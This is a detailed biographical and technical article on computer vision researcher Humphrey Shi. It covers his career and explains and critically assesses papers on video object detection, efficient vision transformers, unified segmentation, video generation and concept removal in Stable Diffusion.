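# Humphrey Shi: career, research and public views

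## Career outline, and video recognition research at Illinois and IBM (2014–2019)

Humphrey Shi researches computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret or produce images and video. He has been a vice president at NVIDIA since November 2025 and is also an associate professor at Georgia Tech. Earlier he earned a doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, worked at IBM, taught at the University of Oregon, started an academic group called SHI Labs and founded Picsart AI Research (PAIR), the laboratory of a photo-editing company. He published most of his papers before 2020 under the name Honghui Shi.

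The dates below follow the University of Illinois' directory page *Humphrey Shi*.

| Dates | Degree or post |
| --- | --- |
| 2005–2009 | Bachelor's degree in engineering physics, Tsinghua University |
| 2014–2016 | Master's degree in electrical and computer engineering, Illinois |
| 2014–2017 | PhD in electrical and computer engineering, Illinois |
| November 2017 – December 2019 | Research staff member, IBM T. J. Watson Research Center |
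| December 2017 – present | Adjunct faculty posts, Illinois |
| June 2019 – July 2023 | University of Oregon: courtesy assistant professor until December 2019, then assistant professor |
| February 2021 – April 2025 | Chief scientist of Picsart and founder of PAIR |
| August 2023 – present | Associate professor, School of Interactive Computing, Georgia Tech |
| November 2025 – present | Vice president, NVIDIA |

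The Illinois directory has no entry for 2009 to 2014. It gives an end date for Shi's role as Picsart's chief scientist, but Georgia Tech's profile page *Humphrey Shi* still listed the role as current in August 2026, sixteen months after that date. The Illinois dates are probably more accurate, since Georgia Tech's page also omitted the NVIDIA post.

### Some terms

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known answers. Researchers compare networks on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images or videos with agreed answers and an agreed scoring method. They tune their systems on a validation set, whose answers they can see. Contest organizers then score the systems on a test set, whose answers they withhold.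 Validation scores tend to be higher, so comparing one team's validation score with another's test score is a mistake.

Much of Shi's later work concerns attention, an operation in which each element of an input draws information from other elements, in proportion to computed weights. In an image the elements are usually small patches. For every patch the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. With these lists stacked into matrices Q, K and V, attention is

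$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of patches, and the score is high where a query and a key match. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, stops the scores from growing with d. The softmax function turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by V gives each patch a weighted average of the values. The computation grows with the number of pairs, so 1,000 patches need a million scores and 2,000 patches need four million. A transformer is a network built mainly from layers of attention. A diffusion model is a program that makes an image by removing noise step by step, often guided by a text prompt.

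In this field, the first author of a paper has normally done most of the work, and the last author usually leads the group. Most of the papers up to 2018 in *Humphrey Shi*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, list his adviser, Thomas Huang, last. By 2021, most list Shi last.

### Thomas Huang's group

Huang ran the Image Formation and Processing group at the university's Beckman Institute. The University of Illinois' *PhD student leads team to success at global visual recognition challenge* (2017) describes Huang, by then a professor emeritus, as "a founding figure in computer vision and image processing".

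Shi worked on several problems there at once. One was super-resolution (computing a sharper image from a coarse one), and he co-wrote papers on it for ordinary photographs and CT scans. Another was scene classification, which he worked on in 2015 with other Illinois and Microsoft researchers. They tried to get more filters (the small pattern detectors inside a vision network) from the same number of weights by taking overlapping windows from one shared array. In that year's ImageNet contest, their modified networks had error rates of 20.8% and 20.9%, compared with 20.7% for their unmodified network.

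Group members Xinchao Wang and Yuchen Fan often co-authored papers with Shi in these years. Apart from the dissertation, dblp lists five papers for Shi in 2017; Wang co-authored all five and Fan three. Yunchao Wei, then at the National University of Singapore, collaborated with Shi even more often, co-authoring ten of Shi's fourteen conference and workshop papers from 2018 and 2019.

Shi's dissertation, *Deep learning in sequential data analysis* (2017), connects the medical and video work. It examines how to add information from a sequence to a network that already handles single images well, without building a new system. A CT scan is a sequence of slices and a video is a sequence of frames, and in both, neighboring images contain clues about each other. Shi applied the idea to super-resolution of CT slices and to detecting and tracking objects in video. Huang chaired the committee, which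 included Shuicheng Yan, a co-author of the video method that Shi's team had already used in competition.

### The ImageNet video contests and Seq-NMS

The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built ImageNet, a large database of labelled images. A yearly contest on it ran from 2010 to 2017, and in 2015 the organizers added the task of finding every object of 30 kinds, such as turtles or motorcycles, in every frame of a video. A program outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. A detection is correct if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5 (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*). The organizers then computed an average precision for each kind of object, which falls when a program misses objects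 or reports false ones. The "accuracy" in the university's accounts is the mean of these figures over all 30 kinds, not the share of objects found.

In 2015 the Illinois team scored a mean average precision of 48.7% on the test set. ImageNet's official results ranked it third among teams that used only the contest's own training data, behind teams that scored 67.8% and 51.5%. By the organizers' count, the leading team won 28 of the 30 object categories and Illinois won none.

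The Illinois system first selected 500 regions per frame that might contain an object, and a 16-layer network then scored each region for each of the 30 kinds of object. These two steps made up a standard detector for single images. The new part was the next step, a method called Seq-NMS.

A detector usually reports the same object many times, in overlapping boxes. The standard remedy is non-maximum suppression (NMS): keep the box with the highest score, delete the boxes that overlap it, and repeat. Han, Khorrami and colleagues (2016), in *Seq-NMS for Video Object Detection*, noticed that NMS often kept a box that was much too large, because large boxes tended to get high scores. Video brings a further problem. An object that is blurred, tiny or half hidden in one frame gets a low score there, even if the detector was sure of it a moment earlier. Seq-NMS assumes that neighboring frames show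 much the same objects in much the same places, and handles the whole clip together:

1. **Selection.** Link two boxes in adjacent frames if their IoU is above 0.5. Among all chains of linked boxes, pick the one whose scores have the largest sum. This does not require trying every chain. Working forward through the clip, the program stores for each box the best total of any chain that ends there.
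2. **Rescoring.** Give every box in the chain the same new score, either the average or the maximum of the old ones.
3. **Suppression.** Take the chain out of the pool, and delete any other box that overlaps one of its members in the same frame with an IoU above 0.3. Then start again with the boxes that remain.

For example, suppose a dog runs behind a post. In the middle frame, the post hides half of the dog, and the detector also reports an oversized box around the dog and post together.

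| Invented scores | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tight box around the dog | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Oversized box | none | 0.50 | none |
| Tight box after Seq-NMS (average) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Suppose the two boxes in frame 2 have an IoU of 0.4. Ordinary NMS with a threshold of 0.3 keeps the oversized box and deletes the correct one, because the oversized box has the higher score (0.50 against 0.30). Seq-NMS links the three tight boxes, but the oversized box is too large to link with any other. The chain's total score is 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.80 = 2.00, against 0.50 for the oversized box alone, so Seq-NMS selects the chain. Averaging gives each box in the chain a score of 2.00 / 3 ≈ 0.67, and the last step removes the oversized box.

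With the same detector, replacing ordinary NMS with the averaging version raised the test score from 43.4% to 48.7%. On the validation set, scores rose most for motorcycles, turtles, red pandas, lizards and sheep, and fell only for trains and whales. Han and colleagues also describe where the method fails. When similar objects are close together, a chain can drift from one to another. And because the method maximizes a sum, adding a box never lowers a chain's total. If the dog in the example leaves the picture and a stray box with a score of 0.05 can be linked to its chain in a fourth frame, the total rises to 2.05. The method therefore adds the box, and averaging raises its score to 0.51.

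The paper also compares its 7.3-point gain from using information across frames with the contest winner's 6.7-point gain. That comparison is generous to Seq-NMS because the 7.3 points come from the validation set, with the best scoring rule chosen separately for each kind of object. On the test set, choosing rules this way did slightly worse than plain averaging. Seq-NMS also started with a weaker detector, which left more mistakes to correct.

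The University of Illinois wrote in 2017 that Shi had led the 2015 team, but neither the paper nor the contest entry supports this. Wei Han is the paper's first author, and Shi is the sixth of nine. Shi is also sixth in the contest entry, where the team listed Pooya Khorrami and Tom Le Paine first and marked them as equal contributors.

Two years later Shi entered again, this time with Yunchao Wei's group in Singapore and the Chinese company Qihoo 360. In ImageNet's 2017 results, Shi's team came second with 75.8% on the test set, behind a team from Imperial College London and the University of Sydney with 81.8%. Shi's team also came second in the three related tasks, which allowed extra training data, required tracking, or did both. Only two teams entered the tracking task with extra data.

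Most of the rise from 48.7% to 75.8% probably came from better networks. Shi told the university that the 2015 system had used 16 layers and the new one "advanced networks with about 100 layers". The new networks were Dual Path Networks, designed by the Singapore and Qihoo researchers. The organizers had also added new clips to the data, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The system still used Seq-NMS. On the 555 validation videos, four networks together reached 80.5%, and Seq-NMS and a correction based on the context of the whole video raised that to 84.5%. The University of Illinois called this validation score the best result reported so far on the ImageNet video data. The winning team's contest entry includes no validation score for comparison.

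On the official list for 2017, Wei comes first and Shi is the only member from Illinois. The university names Shi as leader, says Wei led the Singapore members, and adds Wang and Fan as collaborators.

Other researchers used Seq-NMS as a final step in their detectors for a few more years. *Feature Flow* (2020) moved the suppression to the beginning, which made the method faster without reducing accuracy, and rescored detections with half the average score plus half the maximum. By then Seq-NMS was becoming less useful. *Sequence Level Semantics Aggregation for Video Object Detection* (2019) presented a network that combined information from the whole video internally, and adding Seq-NMS to two versions of it lowered their scores by 0.21 and 0.57 points.

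### Traffic cameras, IBM and honors up to 2019

In 2017 Shi, Zhichao Liu, Fan and Wang entered the first NVIDIA AI City Challenge, a contest on video from traffic cameras. According to *The NVIDIA AI City Challenge*, the organizers' account, 29 university teams labelled 125 hours of footage together and then competed on it. Como (2017), in *Illinois claims victory at NVIDIA AI City Challenge*, reports that the Illinois team came first by a large margin in detecting objects in traffic. The team described its system in *Effective Object Detection from Traffic Camera Videos* (2017) and released the code and models. A University of Washington group won the contest's other track, according to UW ECE's *UW EE-based team wins AI City Challenge* (2017), and the University at Albany reports that its own vehicle detector ranked first on one of the test sets.

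Shi joined IBM's Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, in November 2017. He kept working with Illinois through a joint IBM-Illinois research center, and his co-authors now included Rogério Feris and Jinjun Xiong of IBM and Wen-mei Hwu of Illinois. In 2018 an eight-person IBM team that included Shi published a paper on recognizing activities in video at TRECVID, a yearly evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. The University of Illinois's list of Shi's honors includes first place in that year's TRECVID activity recognition challenge and three IBM awards: one for a research accomplishment, one for inventions and an "Equity Award".

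The same list includes the National Academy of Engineering's US Frontiers of Engineering program for 2019. Georgia Tech describes this as selection among the country's top 100 engineers aged 30 to 45. It is an invitation to a symposium for mid-career engineers, which is a competitive honor but not the same as election to the academy.

The last contest win of the period came in 2019, when SkyNet, a very small object detector, won both categories of the Design Automation Conference's System Design Contest. Entrants wrote programs to find objects in images from drones. According to the conference's *2019 DAC SDC*, the organizers scored entries on accuracy and power use over a hidden dataset, with one category for graphics processors (GPUs) and one for FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can reconfigure.

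Most competitors started from a known network and shrank it until it fitted the device. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *SkyNet*, argue that this wastes effort, because compression steps that save the same amount of memory can cost very different amounts of accuracy. They worked upwards from the hardware instead. They assembled small blocks of layers, measured how fast each block ran on the actual device, and trained rough networks for a few rounds to see which blocks were promising. An automatic search then varied the width of the blocks and the places where the network shrinks the image, and rated each candidate by

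$$\text{fitness} = \text{accuracy} + \alpha\,(\text{estimated delay} - \text{target delay})$$

Since α is negative, a network slower than the target loses points and a faster one gains some.

The finished detector had 0.44 million weights, and its boxes reached an average IoU of 0.73 on the contest data. With the same final stage, ResNet-50, a standard network with 23.5 million weights, reached 0.32, and the smaller ResNet-18 reached 0.61. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network's size is a poor guide to its accuracy on a task like this. However, the gap between the two ResNets is odd given how similar they are, and training difficulties may explain part of it. In the contest itself, SkyNet processed 67 frames per second with an IoU of 0.731 on an embedded NVIDIA GPU, and 25 frames per second with an IoU of 0.716 on the FPGA.

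Xiaofan Zhang is the first of the paper's twelve authors, Shi is tenth, with an IBM affiliation, and the Illinois engineer Deming Chen is last. The team also replaced ResNet-50 with SkyNet in two existing object-tracking programs, which then ran 1.60 and 1.73 times as fast on a desktop GPU with similar or better accuracy.

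## The University of Oregon and SHI Labs: more efficient vision models (2019–2023)

Shi joined the University of Oregon's computer science department in 2019, at first on a courtesy appointment while still at IBM, and became an assistant professor that December. The University of Illinois kept Shi on as an adjunct, and Shi had also been on its graduate faculty since August 2018.

The research group was therefore based at both the University of Oregon and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). Its members gave their affiliation as "SHI Lab @ University of Oregon" on some papers and "SHI Labs @ U of Oregon & UIUC" on others. The group's name comes from Shi's surname.

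### Why vision transformers were expensive

In late 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, or ViT. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through layers of attention. Until then most vision systems had been convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Their design builds in the useful assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn both from examples. ViT beat the best convolutional networks after training on JFT-300M, a huge private dataset, but not when trained only on public datasets the size of ImageNet.

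Large images were also a problem, because the amount of computation in attention grows with the number of pairs of patches. This made plain ViT awkward for detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel with the object or region it belongs to), which usually need larger images than classification does.

Walton's Oregon dissertation, *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), treats the needs for data and computation as one problem, because a model that learns more from each image also needs less training.

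### Compact Transformers

In *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021), Hassani, Walton and colleagues set out to train a transformer from scratch on small datasets. One of their examples was medicine, where researchers may have only a few thousand images of a rare disease and pretraining on ordinary photographs may help little.

They changed ViT in three ways. First they made the network much smaller and cut the image into finer patches.

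Next they changed how the network arrives at its answer. ViT adds one extra token to the patches and reads the answer from that token alone. Hassani and Walton's team dropped it and took a weighted average of all the output tokens, a step they called sequence pooling:

$$z = \text{softmax}\left(g(x)^{T}\right)x$$

Here x holds the output tokens, one per row, and g is a small layer that scores each token. A patch showing a bird can therefore count for more than a patch of sky.

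Finally, they replaced the step that cuts the image into patches with a convolution. ViT's patches do not overlap, which loses information along their borders. Convolution windows can overlap, and convolution also gives the transformer some of the built-in assumptions it lacks.

The team tested mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten categories. Each model below trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data.

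| Model | Weights (millions) | Multiply-add operations per image (billions) | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ViT, 16×16-pixel patches | 85.63 | 0.43 | 83.04% |
| Small ViT, 16×16-pixel patches | 3.89 | 0.02 | 78.45% |
| Small ViT, 4×4-pixel patches | 3.72 | 0.26 | 93.57% |
| The same with sequence pooling | 3.72 | 0.25 | 94.01% |
| With pooling and a two-layer convolution step | 3.85 | 0.29 | 95.04% |
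| With pooling and a one-layer convolution step | 3.76 | 1.19 | 96.53% |

Most of the gain came from the finer patches. A 32×32 image contains 64 patches of 4×4 pixels but only four of 16×16, which gives attention very few patches to compare. Shrinking the network without changing the patches lowered accuracy. The best model has few weights, but it needs almost three times as many operations as the standard ViT.

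That model reached 98.00% after 5,000 epochs of training. The smallest version, with 0.28 million weights, reached 89.75%. Hassani and colleagues also report reaching 90% in under 30 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

Their claim to outperform convolutional networks on small datasets is weaker than it looks. In their own results table, ResNet-110, a convolutional network from 2016, scores 95.08% with 1.73 million weights. That matches the version with a two-layer convolution step, which has more than twice as many weights. On ImageNet, a larger version with 22.36 million weights reached 80.67%, against 79.85% for a ViT of similar size. (The abstract gives 82.71%, which matches neither the results table nor the main text.)

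### Neighborhood attention

Compact Transformers still compared every patch with every other, so large images required a lot of computation. *Neighborhood Attention Transformer* (Hassani, Walton and colleagues, 2022) reduced this computation with neighborhood attention, which compares each image position only with the positions nearest to it.

The main rival was Swin, a transformer that Microsoft researchers had published in 2021. Swin divides the image into separate windows and applies attention inside each one. Two adjacent positions on opposite sides of a window border cannot exchange information in that layer, so the next layer shifts the borders. Neighborhood attention has no fixed borders, because every position has a window of its own. For position i, the output is

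$$\text{NA}(i) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{A_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_i$$

This is the ordinary attention formula, restricted to the nearest neighbors of position i. A_i holds the score between the query at i and each neighbor's key, plus a learned adjustment for that neighbor's relative position. V_i holds the neighbors' values.

Neighborhood attention handles the edges of the image differently from an earlier method, Stand-Alone Self-Attention, which centered a window on every position and filled the part outside the image with zeros. With a 7×7 window, a corner position in the earlier method attends to only 16 real positions. Neighborhood attention moves the window inward, so the corner position still attends to 49. If the neighborhood grows to the size of the image, neighborhood attention becomes identical to full attention.

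The network first reduces a 224×224-pixel image to a 56×56 grid, which has 3,136 positions. Full attention compares about 9.8 million pairs of positions (3,136 × 3,136). Neighborhood attention with a 7×7 neighborhood compares 153,664 (3,136 × 49), which is 64 times fewer. Doubling the image's width and height multiplies the number of comparisons by 16 for full attention, but only by four for neighborhood attention.

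The whole layer saves less than that, because computing the queries, keys and values takes the same amount of work either way. By the paper's formulas, the first layers of the 28-million-weight model, NAT-Tiny, need about 22 times less computation than they would with full attention. The saving shrinks deeper in the network because the grid's height and width are halved three times. By the last stage the grid is 7×7, so a neighborhood covers all of it.

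Neighborhood attention in theory requires exactly as much computation as Swin's windowed attention, but it was harder to run efficiently. Standard software computes attention as a few large matrix multiplications, which suits Swin's separate windows but not overlapping neighborhoods. A version of neighborhood attention built from standard operations ran out of memory on images of 448×448 pixels. The team therefore wrote its own GPU kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor) and released them as a package called NATTEN. With these kernels, pairs of neighborhood attention layers ran up to 40% faster than pairs of Swin layers.

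NAT-Tiny scored 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for a Swin model of the same size and 82.1% for ConvNeXt, a new convolutional network. Neighborhood attention accounts for only about a quarter of the 1.9-point lead over Swin. When Hassani and colleagues replaced Swin's attention with it and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 81.8%. The rest came from overlapping convolutions between stages and from a deeper, narrower network. The extra depth made NAT-Tiny slower overall, at 1,541 images per second compared with Swin's 1,730, though NAT-Tiny used about half the memory.

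NAT's lead over Swin was smaller for large models. On ADE20K, a segmentation benchmark, NAT-Tiny beat the matching Swin model by 2.6 points, but the largest NAT and Swin models tied at 49.7 when the testers combined predictions at several image sizes.

### One model for three kinds of segmentation

Segmentation comes in three forms. In a photograph of three cars on a road, semantic segmentation marks one region for "car" and one for "road". Instance segmentation marks each car separately and ignores the road. Panoptic segmentation marks each car separately and also marks the road.

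By 2022 one design, Mask2Former, could do all three segmentation tasks. Its first author, Bowen Cheng, had written earlier papers with Shi. Mask2Former worked best when researchers trained a separate copy for each task, which on the ADE20K dataset meant three runs of 160,000 training steps and three models to store. *OneFormer* (Jain, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced the three copies with one model trained in a single run of 160,000 steps.

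For each training image, the program picks one of the three tasks at random and derives the correct output from the panoptic labels, which contain enough information for the other two tasks. The model receives the image and a short text, such as "the task is instance", and converts the text into a task token. It copies this token many times and updates the copies with information from the image. Each copy becomes an object query, a list of numbers that the model turns into one proposed region and its label.

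A second signal during training teaches the model how the tasks differ. The program describes the correct answer as a list of phrases. For the photograph above, the instance list has "a photo with a car" three times, the semantic list has one car and one road, and the panoptic list has three cars and one road. Filler phrases bring every list to the same length. A text encoder converts the phrases into text queries, and training pulls each object query towards its own text query and away from the others:

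$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(q_i^{obj}\cdot q_i^{txt}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(q_i^{obj}\cdot q_j^{txt}/\tau)}$$

The loss is small when each of the B object queries matches its own text better than it matches the other queries' texts, and τ controls how sharply the loss penalizes near misses. A second term applies the same comparison from each text to the object queries. After training, the model no longer needs the text encoder.

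The table compares OneFormer with separate Mask2Former models, each trained for one task. All the models used Swin-L, a large Swin network, to extract image features. Panoptic quality measures how well matched regions overlap the true ones and penalizes regions that the model missed or falsely detected. Instance scores are average precision, and semantic scores are mean IoU over all categories.

| Benchmark | Panoptic: OneFormer / Mask2Former | Instance: OneFormer / Mask2Former | Semantic: OneFormer / Mask2Former |
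| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADE20K | 49.8 / 48.7 | 35.9 / 34.9 | 57.0 / 56.1 |
| Cityscapes | 67.2 / 66.6 | 45.6 / 43.7 | 83.0 / 83.3 |
| COCO | 57.9 / 57.8 | 48.9 / 50.1 | 67.4 / 67.2 |

The abstract overstates OneFormer's results by placing it ahead on all three tasks in all three benchmarks. It was clearly better on ADE20K, roughly level on COCO's panoptic and semantic tasks, and 1.2 points behind on COCO's instance task. Jain and colleagues point out that COCO's instance labels differ from its panoptic labels, which OneFormer learned from. When scored against instance labels derived from the panoptic ones, OneFormer was only 0.1 points behind. Its scores were also not the highest of 2022. A Mask2Former model with 1.9 billion weights, almost nine times as many as OneFormer, had reached 62.0 on ADE20K's semantic task.

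The OneFormer paper attributes older designs' trouble with joint training to the lack of a task input, but its own test only partly supports this explanation. A single Mask2Former trained on all three ADE20K tasks matched the separately trained copies on panoptic and semantic segmentation and scored 1.2 points lower on instance segmentation. Joint training could therefore achieve much of the saving without OneFormer's new parts, though these added 0.8 to 2.2 points.

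The task token controls the output. When the team asked for instances instead of a panoptic result, the panoptic quality for background regions fell from 50.2 to 1.5, while the score for countable objects barely changed.

### Later use, collaborators and the CAREER award

Of the three works, neighborhood attention has the clearest record of recent use. *Le-DETR* (2026) uses it in a fast object detector, and Walton lists a 2025 paper that generalizes it. Faster GPU kernels for it became a major part of the group's later work. This is better evidence of continued development than of wide adoption.

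Ali Hassani was central to this line of research. He and Steven Walton contributed equally to Compact Transformers, and he was first author of the neighborhood attention paper and a co-author of OneFormer. In 2022, Hassani and Shi wrote a paper on dilated neighborhood attention, which spaces the neighbors apart to cover a wider area. Using it raised OneFormer's semantic segmentation score on ADE20K from 57.0 to 58.3.

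Walton later led *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022), which used neighborhood attention to generate images. Shi was Walton's adviser until Shi moved to Georgia Tech, when Hank Childs of Oregon took over. Walton also interned for 17 months at Picsart AI Research in Eugene, the university's home city. The lab and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, supported the neighborhood attention and OneFormer papers.

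Jiachen Li co-authored all three works and, according to ML Anthology's *Shi, Humphrey*, went on to lead several papers on matting, which separates a foreground object from its background. Jitesh Jain led OneFormer while also affiliated with the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee, and had earlier led SeMask, a segmentation method. Zhangyang Wang, then a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, had no part in the three main papers but co-authored 19 of the 76 publications that ML Anthology lists for Shi. Most of those 19 concern generating images and video, including Forget-Me-Not, a method for concept forgetting.

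In June 2023, two months before starting at Georgia Tech, Shi received a CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation research grant for early-career faculty. Georgia Tech's *Incoming Associate Professor Takes Holistic View of AI and Computer Vision* ranks the award among the foundation's highest honors for that group.

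## Picsart AI Research: generating images and removing concepts from models (2021–2025)

In 2021 Picsart launched Picsart AI Research (PAIR) under Shi, who also became the company's chief scientist. Shi led the lab for most of the Oregon years. One of its first products removed a photo's background with one tap. Picsart, founded in 2011 and based in Miami, makes an app and website for editing photos and designing graphics. By 2024 it had more than 150 million monthly users, about 85% of them from Generation Z, according to Digiday's *Why Getty Images and Picsart are partnering to train a new AI*.

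In March 2022 Picsart announced fonts designed by AI, a project that had started at a company hackathon the year before. PAIR trained models on a large set of selected fonts to draw glyphs (letters, numbers and symbols) from a keyword. The system then checked the glyphs' quality, converted them to vector outlines (which stay sharp at any size) and packed them into an ordinary font file. Subscribers got just over 30 fonts at first, with more to follow each month. Shi called the release "a great start" and expected the technology to reduce the time and cost of design work.

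Much of PAIR's research was closely related to photo and video editing. Shant Navasardyan of PAIR co-wrote at least 15 of the conference, workshop and journal papers that dblp lists for Shi from 2022 to 2024, on topics such as stabilizing shaky video and filling in missing parts of a photo on a phone. Xingqian Xu, who belonged to both SHI Labs and PAIR, co-wrote at least 11 in the same years. Xu also led Versatile Diffusion, a single model that generates images from text, describes images in text and makes variations of an image. Nicu Sebe of the University of Trento worked with Shi on editing individual objects in a picture, and later on bias in image generators.

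Video generators usually learn from millions of captioned clips. Movsisyan, Tadevosyan and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Video-Zero*, made short videos with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, without further training. Stable Diffusion turns a grid of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. If every frame starts from its own random code, the frames all fit the prompt but show different scenes. The team instead started with one code, partly removed its noise, and shifted it a little further in a chosen direction for each later frame, as if a camera were moving. They then added some noise back to give objects more freedom to move. Using shifted copies of one code keeps the background steady, but the main subject can still change color or shape. So they also altered the model's attention layers so that each frame keeps its own queries but takes its keys and values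 from the first frame. If the prompt asks for a panda, the model builds the panda in every frame from features of the panda in the first. Movsisyan and colleagues judged the results similar to those of systems trained on video, and sometimes better.

### Forget-Me-Not

SHI Labs and PAIR released a second paper on Stable Diffusion in the same month, March 2023. In *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) worried that such models, trained on billions of pictures scraped from the web, learn the faces of people who never agreed to it, copyrighted characters, artists' styles and harmful images. Other researchers had already extracted near-copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion. The team thought cleaning such large datasets was nearly unfeasible, and retraining a model on a small clean dataset greatly narrows what it can generate. They instead proposed concept forgetting, which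 changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, object or style.

Simple ways of doing this have problems. An engineer can delete the words from the model's vocabulary, but the image network stays the same, and deleting "Hillary Clinton" may also spoil pictures of Bill Clinton. An engineer can also retrain the model to match "Johnny Depp" with photos of unrelated men, but details from those photos then appear in other pictures.

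Forget-Me-Not works on cross-attention, the attention that links the words of a prompt to places in the image. The queries come from positions in the image, and the keys and values come from the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words). Each token therefore has an attention map, which holds one weight for every position. The method needs a few real or generated pictures of the concept, and repeats four steps:

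1. Pick one of the pictures and a prompt that names the concept, and add a random amount of noise to the picture.
2. Let the model remove some of the noise, and record its cross-attention maps.
3. Find the concept's tokens in the prompt, and add up the squares of all the weights in their maps.
4. Adjust the model's own weights slightly to make that sum smaller.

In symbols, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{a \in A} \lVert a^{[n]} \rVert^2$$

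where A is the set of all the attention maps and a^[n] is the part of a map that belongs to the concept's tokens. Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a zebra" and the model has only one map, covering four positions.

| Invented weights for "zebra" | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 1.02 |
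| After | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.07 |

The weights of all the tokens at each position add up to one. When the weight of "zebra" at position 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the combined weight of the other tokens rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the model fills that position mostly from "a photo of a". Because the loss squares each weight, the method focuses on the positions where "zebra" had the most weight. Lowering a weight from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the loss by 0.15, while lowering one from 0.1 to zero cuts it by only 0.01.

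This loss does not reward the model for keeping its other concepts. They survive only if the changes stay small, so the result depends heavily on when training stops and which weights it can change. When the team trained the whole image network, it tended to lose its ability to generate pictures sooner, and it sometimes collapsed before forgetting the concept. Training only the cross-attention layers was more reliable.

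Eric Zhang and colleagues could remove a concept from a model with as few as 35 updates, which typically took about 30 seconds. Users can store the changes as a small patch for Stable Diffusion. The team also removed both Elon Musk and Taylor Swift from one model.

The paper also uses forgetting to correct a model. The prompt "A photo of a mango" consistently produced dogs, because people give their dogs that name and post pictures of them. After the model forgot this connection, it produced the fruit. Prompts for James Bond showed other actors once the model had forgotten Daniel Craig. To remove harmful content, the team trained the model on eight nude images it had generated. In the paper's samples, a prompt that had consistently produced nudity then produced clothed people or no person at all.

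### Did the model forget?

The team introduced the Memorization Score to measure forgetting. When the concept is Elon Musk, a text encoder first turns the name into a list of numbers. A technique called textual inversion then uses photographs of Musk to find an invented word that makes the image model reproduce them, and the encoder turns this word into a second list. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The team calculated it for both the original and altered models, averaging five runs because textual inversion is partly random.

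The score fell from 0.943 to 0.848 for Elon Musk and from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh. Of the seven concepts in the paper's table, Van Gogh had the largest drop, at 0.232, and "horse" had the smallest, at 0.069.

The paper defines successful forgetting as any decrease in a concept's score. It sets no threshold, and its algorithm runs until "Concept forgotten" without a numerical test for that condition. A common threshold would be hard to choose, because "Apple" scored 0.696 before any forgetting, almost the same as Van Gogh afterwards. The scores therefore show that the model changed in the intended direction, but not that it stopped producing the concept.

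The paper also has no numerical comparison with rival methods. It uses words and sample pictures to compare Forget-Me-Not with the two simple approaches above. The evidence that other concepts survived is also mostly pictures. After removing Musk and Swift, the team noticed small changes of pose and style in "man" and Bill Gates. They expected closely related concepts to degrade most.

Eric Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble identifying and forgetting abstract concepts and may need manual tuning for each concept.

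### Independent tests

Other researchers later supplied the missing numbers, which are much less favorable. For *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles and used it to test nine removal methods on Stable Diffusion. They removed one style or object at a time, generated new images, and had a classifier identify the style and object in each. In the table, "Removed" is the share of images in which the classifier no longer recognized the target, and "Kept" is the share in which it correctly recognized a style or object that should have survived. ESD and SalUn are two of the rival methods.

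| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.48% | 56.77% | 46.60% | 45.64% | 90.63% | 73.46% |
| ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |

Forget-Me-Not removed most target styles but badly damaged the model, which kept fewer of the other styles than with any other method in the test. A badly damaged model can also get a high removal score because the classifier recognizes little in its pictures. When the target was an object, the model kept most other objects but still produced the target more than half the time. SalUn did better than Forget-Me-Not in five of the six columns and was about two points behind in the sixth.

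When Yihua Zhang and colleagues tested removing a single combination of object and style, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, Forget-Me-Not preserved the style for other objects in 68.73% of images, the highest rate among the nine methods. ESD preserved it in 4.88%. But Forget-Me-Not removed the combination itself in only 45.37% of images, compared with 91.42% for ESD.

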